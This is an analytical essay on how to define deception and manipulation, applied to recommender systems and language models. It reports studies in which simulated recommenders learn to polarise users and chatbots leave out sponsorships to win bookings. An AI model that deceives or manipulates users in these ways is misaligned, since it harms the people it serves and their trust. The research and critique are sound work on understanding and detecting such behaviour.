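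Biologists had the same difficulty with animals. When a female firefly of the genus *Photuris* sees a male of the genus *Photinus*, she may imitate the flashes of a *Photinus* female, lure him in and eat him. She is very unlikely to intend him to believe anything. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain that researchers who wanted to cover such cases required that the sender benefit, rather than that it intend to deceive. They also stopped requiring that the receiver form a false belief. For example, a large bet at poker may not convince an opponent that you have a strong hand, but it can create enough doubt to make him fold.

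A definition of deception that replaces intention with something else must still separate deception from error. If a monkey gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator, it misleads the others without deceiving them.

### Misleading messages that benefit the sender

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed the best-known definition of this kind in his book *Signals* (2010). Under his definition, a message is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and three conditions hold:

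- It lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one.
- The sender does better than if the receiver had known the true state.
- The receiver does worse than if she had known it.

Skyrms's main example is an abstract game, which we can restate using a shop and a shopper. The shopper has one of three needs, all equally likely, and only the shop knows which. Each cell of the table gives the shop's payoff first and the shopper's second.

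| Shopper's need | Buys product A | Buys product B | Buys the house brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Need 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Need 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the shop recommends the house brand for needs 1 and 2, and product B for need 3. A shopper who sees the house brand recommended thinks needs 1 and 2 are equally likely, so she buys it. If she has need 2, the recommendation has raised her probability for need 1, which she doesn't have, from 1/3 to 1/2. The shop earns 10 instead of 2 and she gets 8 instead of 10, so all three of Skyrms's conditions hold.

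Fallis and Lewis object that nothing has misled the receiver. They compare her to someone guessing which of three cups hides a ball. If he lifts one cup and finds nothing, the probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It rises even for the remaining cup that is empty, but he has still learned something. They propose that a message misleads only if it makes the receiver's beliefs as a whole less accurate.

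The Brier score is one measure of inaccuracy. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a shopper gives each state and its true value, which is 1 for the actual state and 0 for the others. For the shopper with need 2, the score falls from 0.67 before the recommendation to 0.50 after it. Her beliefs have become more accurate, so the shop has only withheld information.

A small change makes the shop deceptive. It could label the house brand either "ideal for need 1" or "ideal for need 2" and use the wrong label two times in nine. A shopper with need 2 who sees the wrong label then gives need 1 a probability of 7/9 and her real need only 2/9, which raises her Brier score to 1.21. The shop has no reason to stop, since it gets its highest possible payoff of 10 whatever she needs. Fallis and Lewis count this as deception, although she buys the same product as before and gets the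 same payoff of 8.

They do not require deception to harm the receiver. A white lie can deceive someone for her own good, and even when the receiver does lose, her loss doesn't explain why the sender misled her. They also find Skyrms's test for the sender's benefit too weak. In one of their examples, a misleading message earns the sender 4. Full disclosure would earn 0, but another available message would earn 12. A sender that learned from its results would use the misleading message less over time, so sending it may just be a mistake.

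Fallis and Lewis accept that, under their correction, the predatory firefly's flash is sneaky but not deceptive once males have adapted to her. Males then learn from her flash that a female of one kind or the other is nearby, while the relative odds of a mate and a predator stay the same, so their beliefs become more accurate. Readers who are more confident that the flash is deceptive than they are in any definition may see this as a reason to look for a different definition.

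### Misleading as a function

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define something as deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation and it succeeds. Their definition does not refer to gains or losses. A thing's function, in their sense, is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A function can come from natural selection, as with the firefly's flash, or from a person's intention, as with a lie.

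This definition covers white lies that leave the liar worse off and false rumours that harm both the person who spreads them and the victim. It also covers a stick insect's camouflage, although the insect sends no signal. An honest mistake, such as a monkey's false alarm call, does not count, because misleading others does not explain why monkeys give alarm calls.

The original definition did not specify what counts as "misinformation". In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) require that the receiver acquire or keep a false representation of the world because one thing resembles another. For example, a stick insect resembles a twig, and a lie resembles what an honest speaker would say. A receiver who merely fails to learn the truth no longer counts as deceived. They also point out that a true statement can deceive. If I know you distrust me, I can truthfully tell you that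 a road is dangerous so that you will think it is safe.

Vladimir Krstić, whom Artiga and Paternotte cite as another supporter of a functional theory, extends the theory to people who mislead others unintentionally. In his example, women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna to widen their pupils. Wide pupils can be a sign of sexual arousal, and the false impression that the women were aroused may have made them more attractive. They wanted to be more attractive but could not have known that this depended on misleading anyone.

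A team at a company could likewise test twenty badges next to its products and keep the one that sells the most, without knowing that it works because shoppers mistake it for a safety certificate. On the functional account the badge is deceptive, because its effect on shoppers' beliefs explains why the team kept it. The account may be too broad, though, since ordinary make-up can also qualify as deceptive, even when the wearer only wants to look fashionable.

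### Can fair communication be deceptive?

Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that definitions based on single messages can find deception in perfectly fair arrangements. In the shop game, the shop's favourite policy gives it 10 on average and the shopper 8.7. Her favourite gives her 10 and the shop 4.7. A neutral designer might split the difference, so that the shop gets 7.3 and she gets 9.3. One policy that does this is:

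- For need 1, the shop recommends the house brand 70% of the time and product A otherwise.
- For need 2, it recommends the house brand 30% of the time and product B otherwise.
- For need 3, it always recommends product B.

When a shopper with need 2 sees the house brand recommended, the probability she gives to her real need falls from 33% to 30%. The shop earns 10 instead of 2, and she gets 8 instead of 10. The recommendation is therefore deceptive under Skyrms's definition. Martínez adds that it misleads her by Fallis and Lewis's standard, since her Brier score rises by 0.31. But the policy as a whole treats both sides equally. He concludes that we should judge the whole system of messages before we accuse a sender of manipulation.

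One could reply that the shop only withholds information. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, had already taken this view of the shop's preferred policy, under which the shopper always acts on a true message, "need 1 or need 2". The reply is less convincing for the designer's policy, which moves the shopper's beliefs away from the truth. Artiga and Paternotte could answer that a shopper who puts the odds at 70 to 30 is uncertain and has no false belief.

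The simplest reply is to accept the result. If white lies are possible, deception can be part of a fair or even kind arrangement. Martínez does not reject Skyrms's definition. His example shows that finding deception in a system does not settle whether the system exploits anyone.

### The naive user and the informed one

In the running example, an item suits the user with probability 0.3. The table shows how accurate her beliefs are under different policies. The error is the squared difference between her estimated probability that the item suits her and the truth (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all visits.

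| Platform's policy | What the user thinks the policy is | Her estimate after a recommendation | Average error | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | – | 0.21 | 0 |
| Recommends 60% of items | The true policy | 50% | 0.15 | 0 |
| Recommends everything | The true policy | 30% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Recommends everything | Full honesty | 100% | 0.70 | −0.4 |

The user who knows the 60% policy has more accurate beliefs than she would without the platform. Half of the recommendations are bad, but she expects this. In the last two rows, the same platform sends the same messages to both users. The informed user neither learns nor loses anything, while the naive user ends up with much less accurate beliefs and loses 0.4 per visit.

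This suggests that the platform misleads users because its policy differs from the one they believe it uses. A formal result supports this idea. If a user knows the true policy and applies Bayes' rule, she can never expect a message to make her beliefs less accurate on average by a measure such as the Brier score.

Fallis and Lewis discuss a similar proposal by Gregory McWhirter. In his model, receivers know how senders use a message on average, and a rogue sender benefits by using it differently. If most people who say "I am innocent" are telling the truth, a guilty person can benefit by saying it too. A platform that secretly loosens its policy takes advantage of its own past honesty in the same way.

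However, a gap counts as deception only if it makes the recommendation look better than it is and the platform's gain or purpose explains why the gap persists. Suppose the user expects the 60% policy, but the platform is honest. When it recommends an item, she puts the chance that it suits her at 50%, although it is certain to. She is too cautious, but the recommendation has still moved her toward the truth. A software fault could also create a harmful gap that nobody wanted and that benefits nobody, but that would be an error rather than deception.

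Whether a gap is necessary for deception is harder to settle. Under the 60% policy, the platform recommends an item that does not suit the user on 30% of visits. On each of these visits, the probability she gives to the truth falls from 70% to 50%, and the platform earns 1 instead of 0. The platform therefore meets Skyrms's conditions for deception and those of Fallis and Lewis, even though the user knows its policy. Fallis and Lewis remark that a poker player can deceive an opponent who knows that he bluffs.

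Shea and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a very similar case. All high-quality males of a species send a costly signal, and so do some low-quality ones. The females respond as well as they can to this mixture, but a low-quality male's signal still deceives a female who mates with him because of it. Shea and colleagues take a message to mean the state in which both sides gain from the receiver's response. In the running example, a recommendation therefore means "this item suits you", which is false half the time under the 60% policy.

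A single recommendation can deceive a user who knows the platform's recommendation policy, but her beliefs can be wrong on average only if she is mistaken about the policy. A platform can do far more damage to a user who is mistaken in this way, because a user who knows the policy can always protect herself by ignoring bad advice.

Her continued trust is also weak evidence that the platform is honest. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has linked deception to uses of a signal that, if more common, would make receivers stop listening. The 60% policy fits this description because she would ignore all recommendations if any more of them were bad. But *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (Martínez, 2015) presents games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the flow of information.

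### OkCupid's false match scores

The dating site OkCupid shows two users a match percentage, which it calculates from their answers to questions about themselves and what they want in a partner. In July 2014, OkCupid's co-founder Christian Rudder published a blog post, "We Experiment on Human Beings!", describing a test of whether the percentage helped people find good matches or merely worked by suggestion.

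OkCupid told pairs with a calculated match of 30% that their match was 90%. These pairs sent each other more first messages than pairs who saw the true figure, and their first messages were more likely to lead to a conversation, which OkCupid defined as an exchange of at least four messages. The site then did the reverse, telling some pairs with a match of 90% that theirs was 30%. The table shows how often a first message led to a conversation.

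| Calculated match | Site showed 30% | Site showed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Pairs shown a false 90% match score did about as well as pairs whose real 90% the site had hidden. Rudder concluded that the myth of compatibility was as effective as the truth, though pairs did best when they had a high score and were told so. The site told users their correct scores after the experiment. Rudder published the post a few weeks after an outcry over a Facebook experiment on users' emotions, and defended such tests as a normal part of running a website.

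Unlike the other cases in this section, this one involves a plainly false statement, so any good definition should count it as deception. The traditional definition does, because the site intended users to believe the scores. The functional definition does too, because a false score could serve its purpose in the experiment only if people believed it. Fallis and Lewis's conditions are also met if what the company learned counts as a benefit.

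Skyrms's definition gives a less certain answer because it requires a loss to the receiver. The pairs who saw a false 90% had more conversations, and nobody knows whether they were worse off. It would be strange if whether they were deceived depended on how their dates went, which is a good reason to drop the requirement.

The experiment also shows why we need to judge single messages as well as policies. In 2014, users assumed that the site calculated every score in the same way, so they were wrong about its policy. Suppose the site had announced that one in a hundred of its 90% scores was false. An informed user would discount these scores very slightly and be right on average. But a pair who saw a false 90% would be almost as wrong about each other as the pairs in 2014, and the site would have deceived them too.

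### Three cases without a false statement

The definitions disagree more when everything on the screen is true.

| Definition | Unlabelled sponsored result | True but unrepresentative news | Slow release of truthful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Yes, if somebody meant to hide the payment | Only if somebody meant to distort the picture | No |
| Skyrms | Yes, if the user also ends up worse off | Yes, if the false picture earns money and harms the user | Arguably, when she leaves with the wrong answer |
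| Fallis and Lewis | Yes, if the missing label misleads her | Yes, if the false picture earns money | Arguably, when she leaves with the wrong answer |
| Artiga and Paternotte | Yes, if it works by passing for an unpaid result | Yes, if the false picture explains the selection | No |
| Gap between real and believed policy | Yes, if she thinks all advertisements carry labels | Yes, if she takes the feed for a fair sample | Only if she expects a quick answer |

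An unlabelled sponsored result can be more deceptive when the site labels other advertisements than when it labels none, at least for a user who understands the labelling. Suppose 20 of 100 search results are paid, and the site labels 15 of them. Of the 85 results without a label, 5 are paid. A user who knows these figures puts the chance that an unlabelled result is paid at about 6%, compared with 20% for results in general. When she looks at one of those five, the missing label has made her estimate less accurate. If the site labelled nothing, her estimate would stay at 20%.

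A user who mistakes an unlabelled advertisement for an ordinary result may still be seeing the best product for her. Her belief about the product is then true, and she is wrong only about why she is seeing it. Under Skyrms's definition this is not deception, because she loses nothing. On Artiga and Paternotte's account it can be, since the advertisement passes for an ordinary result much as a stick insect passes for a twig, but that depends on why the label is missing. If the site omits the label because people trust unpaid results more, the omission's function is to mislead them, but if a fault removed it, the site has made an error.

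Suppose burglary in a city is no more common than last year, but a news feed shows five times as many reports of it because people click on them. Every report is accurate. A reader who treats the feed as a fair sample will think burglary has risen sharply, while one who knows how the feed selects stories will not.

Under the definitions that require a benefit or a function, whether this case counts as deception depends on what earns the platform money. If readers would click just as often knowing the true burglary rate, their false belief is only a by-product. If they return because they are afraid, and accurate figures would calm them, the platform profits from the false belief itself. A platform could test which is true by showing the official figures beside the reports to a random group of readers and comparing their later use of the feed with that of other readers.

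**A slow release of truthful information.** In the laptop example, the user knows about the delay and her belief doesn't change while she waits, so nothing misleads her. Skyrms's conditions hold in the 8% of visits that end with the wrong laptop, because the platform has earned more and she has done worse than if she had known from the start which laptop was right. But the platform doesn't gain from her choosing one laptop rather than the other, so her mistake has no function.

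Delaying an answer becomes deceptive if the site lets the visitor think the answer is close. A visitor who wants to see actor number 17 might never have started if she had known he was sixteen clicks away.

### How manipulation differs from deception

Some ways of influencing people do not depend on giving them a false belief. Artiga and Paternotte mention parasites that alter the nervous system of small crustaceans so they swim near the surface, where predators are more likely to eat them. The parasite controls its host's behaviour without making it believe anything.

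Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but many describe it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. Deception does not require such a weakness, since OkCupid's users may have reasoned well from a false number. In the model of moreish content, the platform keeps the user longer than she would choose on reflection, which may be manipulation but is not deception, because she has no false belief.

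Martínez warns against calling every conflict of interest manipulation. In the shop game, the shopper sends no messages, so she can't deceive the shop. But by refusing to buy the house brand, she can hold the shop to a policy that gives her 10 every time and leaves it with an average of 4.7. He argues that if the shop manipulates her when it gets its favourite policy, she must be manipulating the shop when she gets hers. Neither manipulates the other if manipulation requires bypassing someone's reasoning, since both are only driving a hard bargain.

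One way to tell deception from manipulation is to ask whether learning the truth would change what the user does. The naive user would stop following recommendations once she knew that the platform recommends everything, and her losses would end. A person in financial trouble may know what a payday loan costs and still accept one when a chatbot suggests it at her most vulnerable moment. More information would do little for her because she was not mistaken about the loan.

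## Deliberate misleading or relayed output

Under a functional definition, a recommendation can deceive a user although nobody meant it to. A defender of the system can accept this and still deny that it misleads her deliberately. On this view, a ranker only relays what its optimiser has produced. The argument has three premises:

1. Misleading someone deliberately means aiming to give her a false belief.
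2. A ranker represents users' predicted responses, not their beliefs.
3. Those predictions fix what the ranker shows.

If all three are true, a ranker does not mislead anyone deliberately. The people who choose its objective could still be misleading users deliberately, just as a shopkeeper who tampers with his scales deliberately cheats his customers.

### Is a false belief the aim?

The premise about aims separates deliberate misleading from side effects. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. He knew the fire would destroy the car, but that was not why he lit it. The false impression left by a news feed full of burglary reports could be a side effect of the same kind.

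Some researchers define AI deception without mentioning intention. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A 2025 survey with the same title takes its definition from the study of animal signals. These definitions can help find harmful systems, but they do not contradict the premise, which concerns only deliberate misleading.

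*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites an English judge's four-part test for the civil wrong of deceit. A person commits deceit if he represents something as a fact, knows that it is false and intends the victim to act on it, and the victim does so to her detriment. A car dealer who winds back an odometer meets this test, even though he wants the buyer to hold a false belief only as a way to get her money.

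Criminal law often treats a side effect as intended if it was almost certain, a concept called oblique intent. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it obliquely intends to kill the passengers. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton warns that under a narrow definition of intent, unacceptable outcomes can count as unintended side effects.

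The premise is therefore plausible only if "aiming" at a false belief includes using that belief as a means to another goal. In that sense, a ranker that aims at clicks could also aim at false beliefs, if those beliefs are how it gets the clicks.

### Does a ranker represent beliefs?

X's ranker predicts fifteen user responses and combines them into a weighted score. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes similar scores as typical of modern recommenders. None of these scores includes a term for what the user will believe.

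Some formulas do, however, include an estimate of whether a post is misleading. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes a simplified example:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Suppose a recommender system expects responses worth 6.2 points from a post, but subtracts 4 points because it estimates a 40% chance that the post is clickbait. The post scores 2.2 and still ranks above an honest one that scores 1.5. The system showed the post despite a sign that it was misleading. But because that sign lowered the post's score, the example is evidence of what the system can detect, not that it aims to mislead.

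A more serious objection is that users' beliefs and interests can affect a ranker's results even if the ranker does not represent them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

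Her interest in politics therefore affects the system's success, even though none of its variables represents that interest. If recommendations can change such interests, they can also change later clicks. A system that learns by trial and error could find recommendations that do this without having a description of how they work.

### Do the predictions settle the matter?

A ranking system with a trained model and fixed weights always produces the same ranking from the same predictions, but this does not show that the system has no aim. A chess program's calculations also determine its moves, and saying that it gave up a rook to win the queen is still informative. Whether a system has an aim depends on what its calculations respond to.

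According to *CTRL-Rec*, platforms typically choose the weights through A/B tests, in which they show different versions of the system to different groups of users and compare the results. If one set of weights wins because it favours misleading posts, users' false beliefs help explain why the platform uses those weights, even though the ranker only predicts likes and replies.

### Definitions of intention for algorithms

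Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply it to software. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

The simple idea needs a correction for acts done for several reasons. In one example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch because he wants both of them dead. He would still plant it if it could kill only one of them, whichever it was, so the simple idea implies that he intends neither death. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the act.

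Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately. When the alternative to a harmful act would have been safer but more costly, the degree of blame is

(p − p′) × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N

where p is the probability of the bad outcome under the act and p′ its probability under the alternative. N determines how far cost serves as an excuse, and a larger N makes it a weaker one. In the running example, a platform that recommends everything gives a naive user a false belief on 70% of visits, while an honest platform never does. Suppose we count the 0.7 per visit that honesty would lose the platform as its cost. With N = 7, the degree of blame is

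0.7 × (7 − 0.7)/7 = 0.63

and with N = 1.4 it is 0.35. The formula does not mention intention, so the platform could be to blame for the false beliefs even if the relay argument is sound.

Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, can foresee that its action may cause the result, and either aims at the result or had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. A ranker will nearly always meet the last condition, because some other ranking would have misled fewer people. But a simple click ranker cannot observe or infer what users believe, so it does not directly intend their false beliefs.

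Ward and colleagues define an agent as intending an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

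Ward and colleagues apply their definition of intention to a recommender that earns a reward of 1 whenever the user watches. The user watches anything that matches her taste, and also anything addictive. A system that always shows her addictive videos intends her to watch, because if she were certain to watch anyway, it could show any other video and earn the same reward. The system also earns 1 if she falls asleep with the app running, but it does not intend this, because nothing it shows makes a difference. Ward and colleagues point out that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the opposite, wrong answer in both cases.

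They also offer a version based on behaviour alone, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. The two versions agree for a system that always adapts optimally. But the behavioural version is very broad and, read loosely, might even apply to a thermostat, which stops heating a room that the sun has already warmed.

### A test with two headlines

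Suppose a news app can put either of two headlines on the same article. The table shows how many readers click in three situations.

| Situation | Accurate headline | Misleading headline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers | 5% | 8% |
| Readers hold the false belief whichever headline they see | 8% | 8% |
| Readers know the truth | 5% | 4% |

The app chooses the misleading headline for ordinary readers. The middle row applies the test by Ward and colleagues. When readers hold the false belief anyway, the accurate headline is just as good, so the false belief was the reason for the choice. The last row applies a more practical test, which is whether the system would act differently if the false belief no longer raised its objective. It would, because the accurate headline now gets more clicks.

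If the misleading headline had done better only because of a nicer photograph, it would have kept its lead in all three rows, and the false belief would have been a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car.

### Diagrams that show an incentive

Researchers can sometimes rule out an intention before they run any test. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a system and its surroundings as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect them through the user's opinions:

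Posts → opinions → clicks

A system can have an incentive to change a user's opinions only if a causal path runs from its decision, through those opinions, to its objective. Ward and colleagues prove that the system can intend to change them only under the same condition. The absence of a path therefore rules out both, but its presence shows only that an incentive is possible, since changing the user's opinions might lose more clicks than it gains.

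Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts from her original opinions, rather than for her actual clicks. Changing her opinions would then not increase the system's reward.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the path may return through the model. If designers build the model from data about people already influenced by recommendations, a change in how people respond to influence will change the model and therefore the recommendations. On one plausible reading, the system would then still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

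### A ranker that predicts the next click

A ranker that earns credit only for the next click has no incentive to change the user's opinions for later, such as by gradually shifting her politics. It can still have an incentive to show clickbait, because she reads the headline before she clicks, and a false belief about the article can help produce the click.

If all readers of the two headlines suddenly learned the truth, the trained ranker would still choose the misleading one, because its predictions come from old data. It would switch only after new clicks had entered the data, or after the next round of training. The ranker therefore passes the test only when considered together with its training process.

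This is the strongest form of the relay argument, since the part that produces the list does not respond to beliefs. But it also limits what the argument can show. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. By that standard, the candidate agent is the whole loop of ranking, logging and retraining, and that loop does favour false beliefs when they bring in clicks.

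### A learner rewarded over months

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. If the reward is clicks over several months, a recommendation that gets few clicks today can still increase the total by changing the user in a way that leads to more clicks later.

Suppose a system shows a user one article a day. She has a 60% chance of clicking on a neutral article. Her chance of clicking on a partisan one is 40% until ten days of partisan articles have shifted her views, and then it rises to 80%.

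| Days | Expected clicks, neutral articles | Expected clicks, partisan articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 100 | 60 | 76 |

A recommender that maximizes only the chance of the next click shows a user neutral articles, while one that maximizes clicks over a hundred days shows her partisan ones. If her views could not change, partisan articles would bring only 40 clicks in a hundred days, and the second system would get more clicks by not showing them. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, the second system therefore intends to change her views.

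This doesn't mean that the system intends to mislead her. If accurate partisan articles shifted her views just as well as false ones, giving her a false belief would not help the system meet its objective. The system would be trying to change her, which many people would call manipulation, but any false belief would be a side effect.

Many such systems never work out a plan and only store estimates of how much reward tends to follow each action. Ashton argues that they still plan implicitly, because the estimates carry information about later rewards back to earlier choices. On this view, their behaviour can be called deliberate even without an explicit plan.

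### Simulated users who change

Researchers have shown in simulations that learning systems can find such strategies. In 2020, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied what they called auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes the population of users it serves. It can attract people whose responses are easy to predict, or make its current users easier to predict. They trained a population of small neural networks in parallel, a simpler method than the reinforcement learning since proposed for feeds.

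Kasirzadeh and Evans tested Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, on simulated readers of political content. The system consistently learned to polarise readers with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new views succeeded more reliably. They call this "user tampering", and describe their simulation as much smaller than a real recommendation problem.

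Researchers then tried two remedies. Carroll and others (2022), as summarised by Kasirzadeh and Evans, changed the system's objective to discourage it from shifting users' preferences. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) returned to Krueger's simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. By default, the system gradually encouraged predictable users to use the platform more and develop even more predictable tastes. The researchers then trained it so that it gained nothing from changing users' tastes.

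Removing the recommender's incentive to change users' tastes reduced the change but did not stop it. In this simulation, a user's preferences drift faster the more often she sees the same topic, and an accurate recommender keeps showing her the topics she likes. A company could therefore truthfully say that its recommender has no incentive to change users' tastes, even though the recommender still changes them.

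In all these simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how people change. The simulations show that a learning system can exploit a weakness when there is one, but they do not show how easily real people's opinions shift. The Facebook and Instagram experiment found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility. This is evidence against large and easy shifts of that kind, but the experiment did not test a system trained to produce them.

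### Do deployed systems plan that far ahead?

There is little public evidence on this. The kind of score that X published covers only responses to the post itself, and *CTRL-Rec* presents this kind of score as the norm. But Kasirzadeh and Evans report that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning.

An auditor who knows that a platform uses reinforcement learning would also need to know γ to tell how far ahead the system plans. This is the weight the system gives to each day's reward relative to the previous day's. In the example with partisan articles, shifting the user's views increases the system's total discounted reward only if γ¹⁰ is above 0.5, so γ must be above about 0.93. A system with a γ of 0.9 would keep showing her neutral articles, and one with a γ of 0.95 would switch to partisan ones.

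A platform can also favour long-term influence even if none of its systems plans ahead. Suppose it runs an A/B test between ranking weights that favour neutral articles and weights that favour partisan ones. After two weeks, the neutral version leads by 8.4 clicks per user to 7.2, but after five weeks the partisan version leads by 24 to 21. If the platform waits five weeks and keeps the winner, it selects the version that changes people's views, although both rankers predict only the next click. Choosing between versions in an A/B test could create a pressure similar to the one in Krueger's simulation, which trained a population of recommenders.

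A system's horizon is therefore at least as long as the tests its operator uses to choose between versions. A longer test can protect users by revealing that they tire of clickbait and leave, or it can reward the system for influencing them, depending on what the platform measures at the end.

### A recommender with a destination

In the simulations, influence over users was a by-product of the search for clicks. *Influential Recommender System* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender designed to influence users. The operator chooses an item, and the system leads the user toward it through a series of recommendations she is likely to accept.

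In their example, the operator wants Eric to watch the romance *The Notebook*, but he has so far watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*. The system first recommends *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*, all directed by James Cameron. *Avatar* also has a love story, which prepares Eric for *Titanic*, and from there *The Notebook* is a natural next step. The system also estimates how open each user is to influence and moves faster with users who are easily influenced.

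Zhu and colleagues tested it on Last.fm listening records and MovieLens film ratings, with target items picked at random. Within 20 steps, it reached the target for 14.2% of Last.fm users and 25.9% of MovieLens users. Ordinary recommenders, which follow a user's existing interests, almost never reached the target.

These figures do not show that anybody's taste changed. Zhu and colleagues assumed that users accept every recommendation, and counted a success whenever the system recommended the target within the limit. They used a second recommender to estimate whether users' interest in the target had grown. On the Last.fm data, this second recommender's top 20 predictions for the next item in a user's real history included the correct item less than 5% of the time.

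The intention to influence is still clear, because the target is one of the system's inputs. If the operator changes the target, the path changes too. But the system can influence Eric without giving him a false belief, since he may enjoy every film and end up with broader taste.

Eric could still be wrong about why he is seeing these films. If the site labels them "picked for your taste" when it is promoting *The Notebook*, the label misleads him. The network that selects the films has no variable for what Eric thinks its purpose is, so it would recommend the same films if he knew the real reason. The operator chose the label, so the test for deception should be whether the operator would keep it if it no longer made people more willing to watch.

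### A language model with a sponsor in its instructions

Language models fit the relay argument least well, because they can respond directly to what a user appears to know or want. Ward and colleagues showed this with GPT-4. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin. GPT-4 stopped urging him to call once help was guaranteed, which is evidence that it gave its first answer in order to get him help.

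They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It wrote out a plan to get the user to say "monkey" and then "banana", so it treated one response as a means to another.

The same method could test the chatbots that promoted sponsored flights. A researcher could tell the model that the user will book the sponsored flight whatever it writes. If the model then mentions a sponsorship that it had previously left out, this suggests that the omission was meant to win the booking. If it still leaves the sponsorship out, the omission looks more like a habit. GPT-3.5 hardly responded to the size of the commission, which also points to habit.

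One of the tests by Ward and colleagues shows how this method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence named the explosive, which may have made the model recognise what the text was about or made it more cautious. This explanation is likelier than the one a naive use of the test would give, that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A test of sponsored answers would therefore need control versions with other added sentences, and many repetitions of each.

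### Between intention and accident

There are several possibilities besides deliberate misleading and innocent relaying. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger distinguish incentives, intent, harm and covertness as four dimensions of manipulation. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another.

| System | Incentive | Intent | Harm | Covertness |
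|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-click ranker | To create false beliefs that produce clicks | In the training loop, if at all | Often just a wasted click | The user does not see why a post ranks high |
| Learner rewarded over months | To change lasting opinions | Yes, if it stops when opinions cannot change | Depends on the change | High, because the change is gradual |
| Influential Recommender System | To create a taste for the target | Yes, by design | Possibly none | High, unless the site names the target |
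| Language model with a sponsor | To sell the sponsor's product | Open to testing | A higher fare, in the flight experiments | High when the answer hides the sponsorship |

Separating the dimensions lets a regulator act on incentives or harm without first deciding whether software has intentions. It does not show how much weight each dimension should get, and people who disagree about the weights will still disagree about which systems are manipulative.

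The philosopher Michael Klenk places less weight on intent and argues that manipulation is a form of carelessness. On his account, a manipulator tries to influence someone without caring whether the method shows that person any good reasons to respond. A salesman who says whatever works manipulates his customers, even if some of what he says is true and useful. So does a company that keeps whichever badge sells most without asking why it works. The account may be too broad, because it could also count a catchy jingle as manipulation.

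Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes a similar indifference in the bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true, while a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead others away from it. This suggests a different test from the one with the headlines. It would check whether the system treats a true post and a false post differently when both have the same predicted responses. A ranker that uses only predicted responses will treat them the same. One with a penalty for clickbait might not, so it is not entirely indifferent.

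*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a formal test that counts a sender as deceptive if it intends to influence the receiver's decision and the receiver believes something false that the sender does not believe. The sender need not believe the opposite, so the test, read literally, could classify as deceptive a ranker that seeks clicks and has no beliefs at all.

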